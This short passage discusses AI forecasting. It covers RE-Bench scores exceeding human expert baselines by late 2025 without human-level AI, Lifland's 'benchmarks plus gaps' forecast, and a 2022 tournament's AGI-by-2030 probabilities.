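AI has passed human baselines on some benchmarks without becoming human-level. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 13% above a baseline set by human experts, and AI companies still needed their researchers. Beating people on RE-Bench is therefore not enough for human-level AI, though few trend forecasters believed it was. A "benchmarks plus gaps" forecast like Lifland's can be wrong only if AI closes the listed gaps and still can't do the work, or if the forecast date passes with the gaps still open. Neither has happened yet.

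Nearly all the AGI forecasts that have come due were too early. This is some evidence about the people who made them, but it doesn't show what score or time horizon would be high enough for AGI, because the forecasts rarely named one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and domain experts gave 9%. That question doesn't set a threshold either, and instead asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists.
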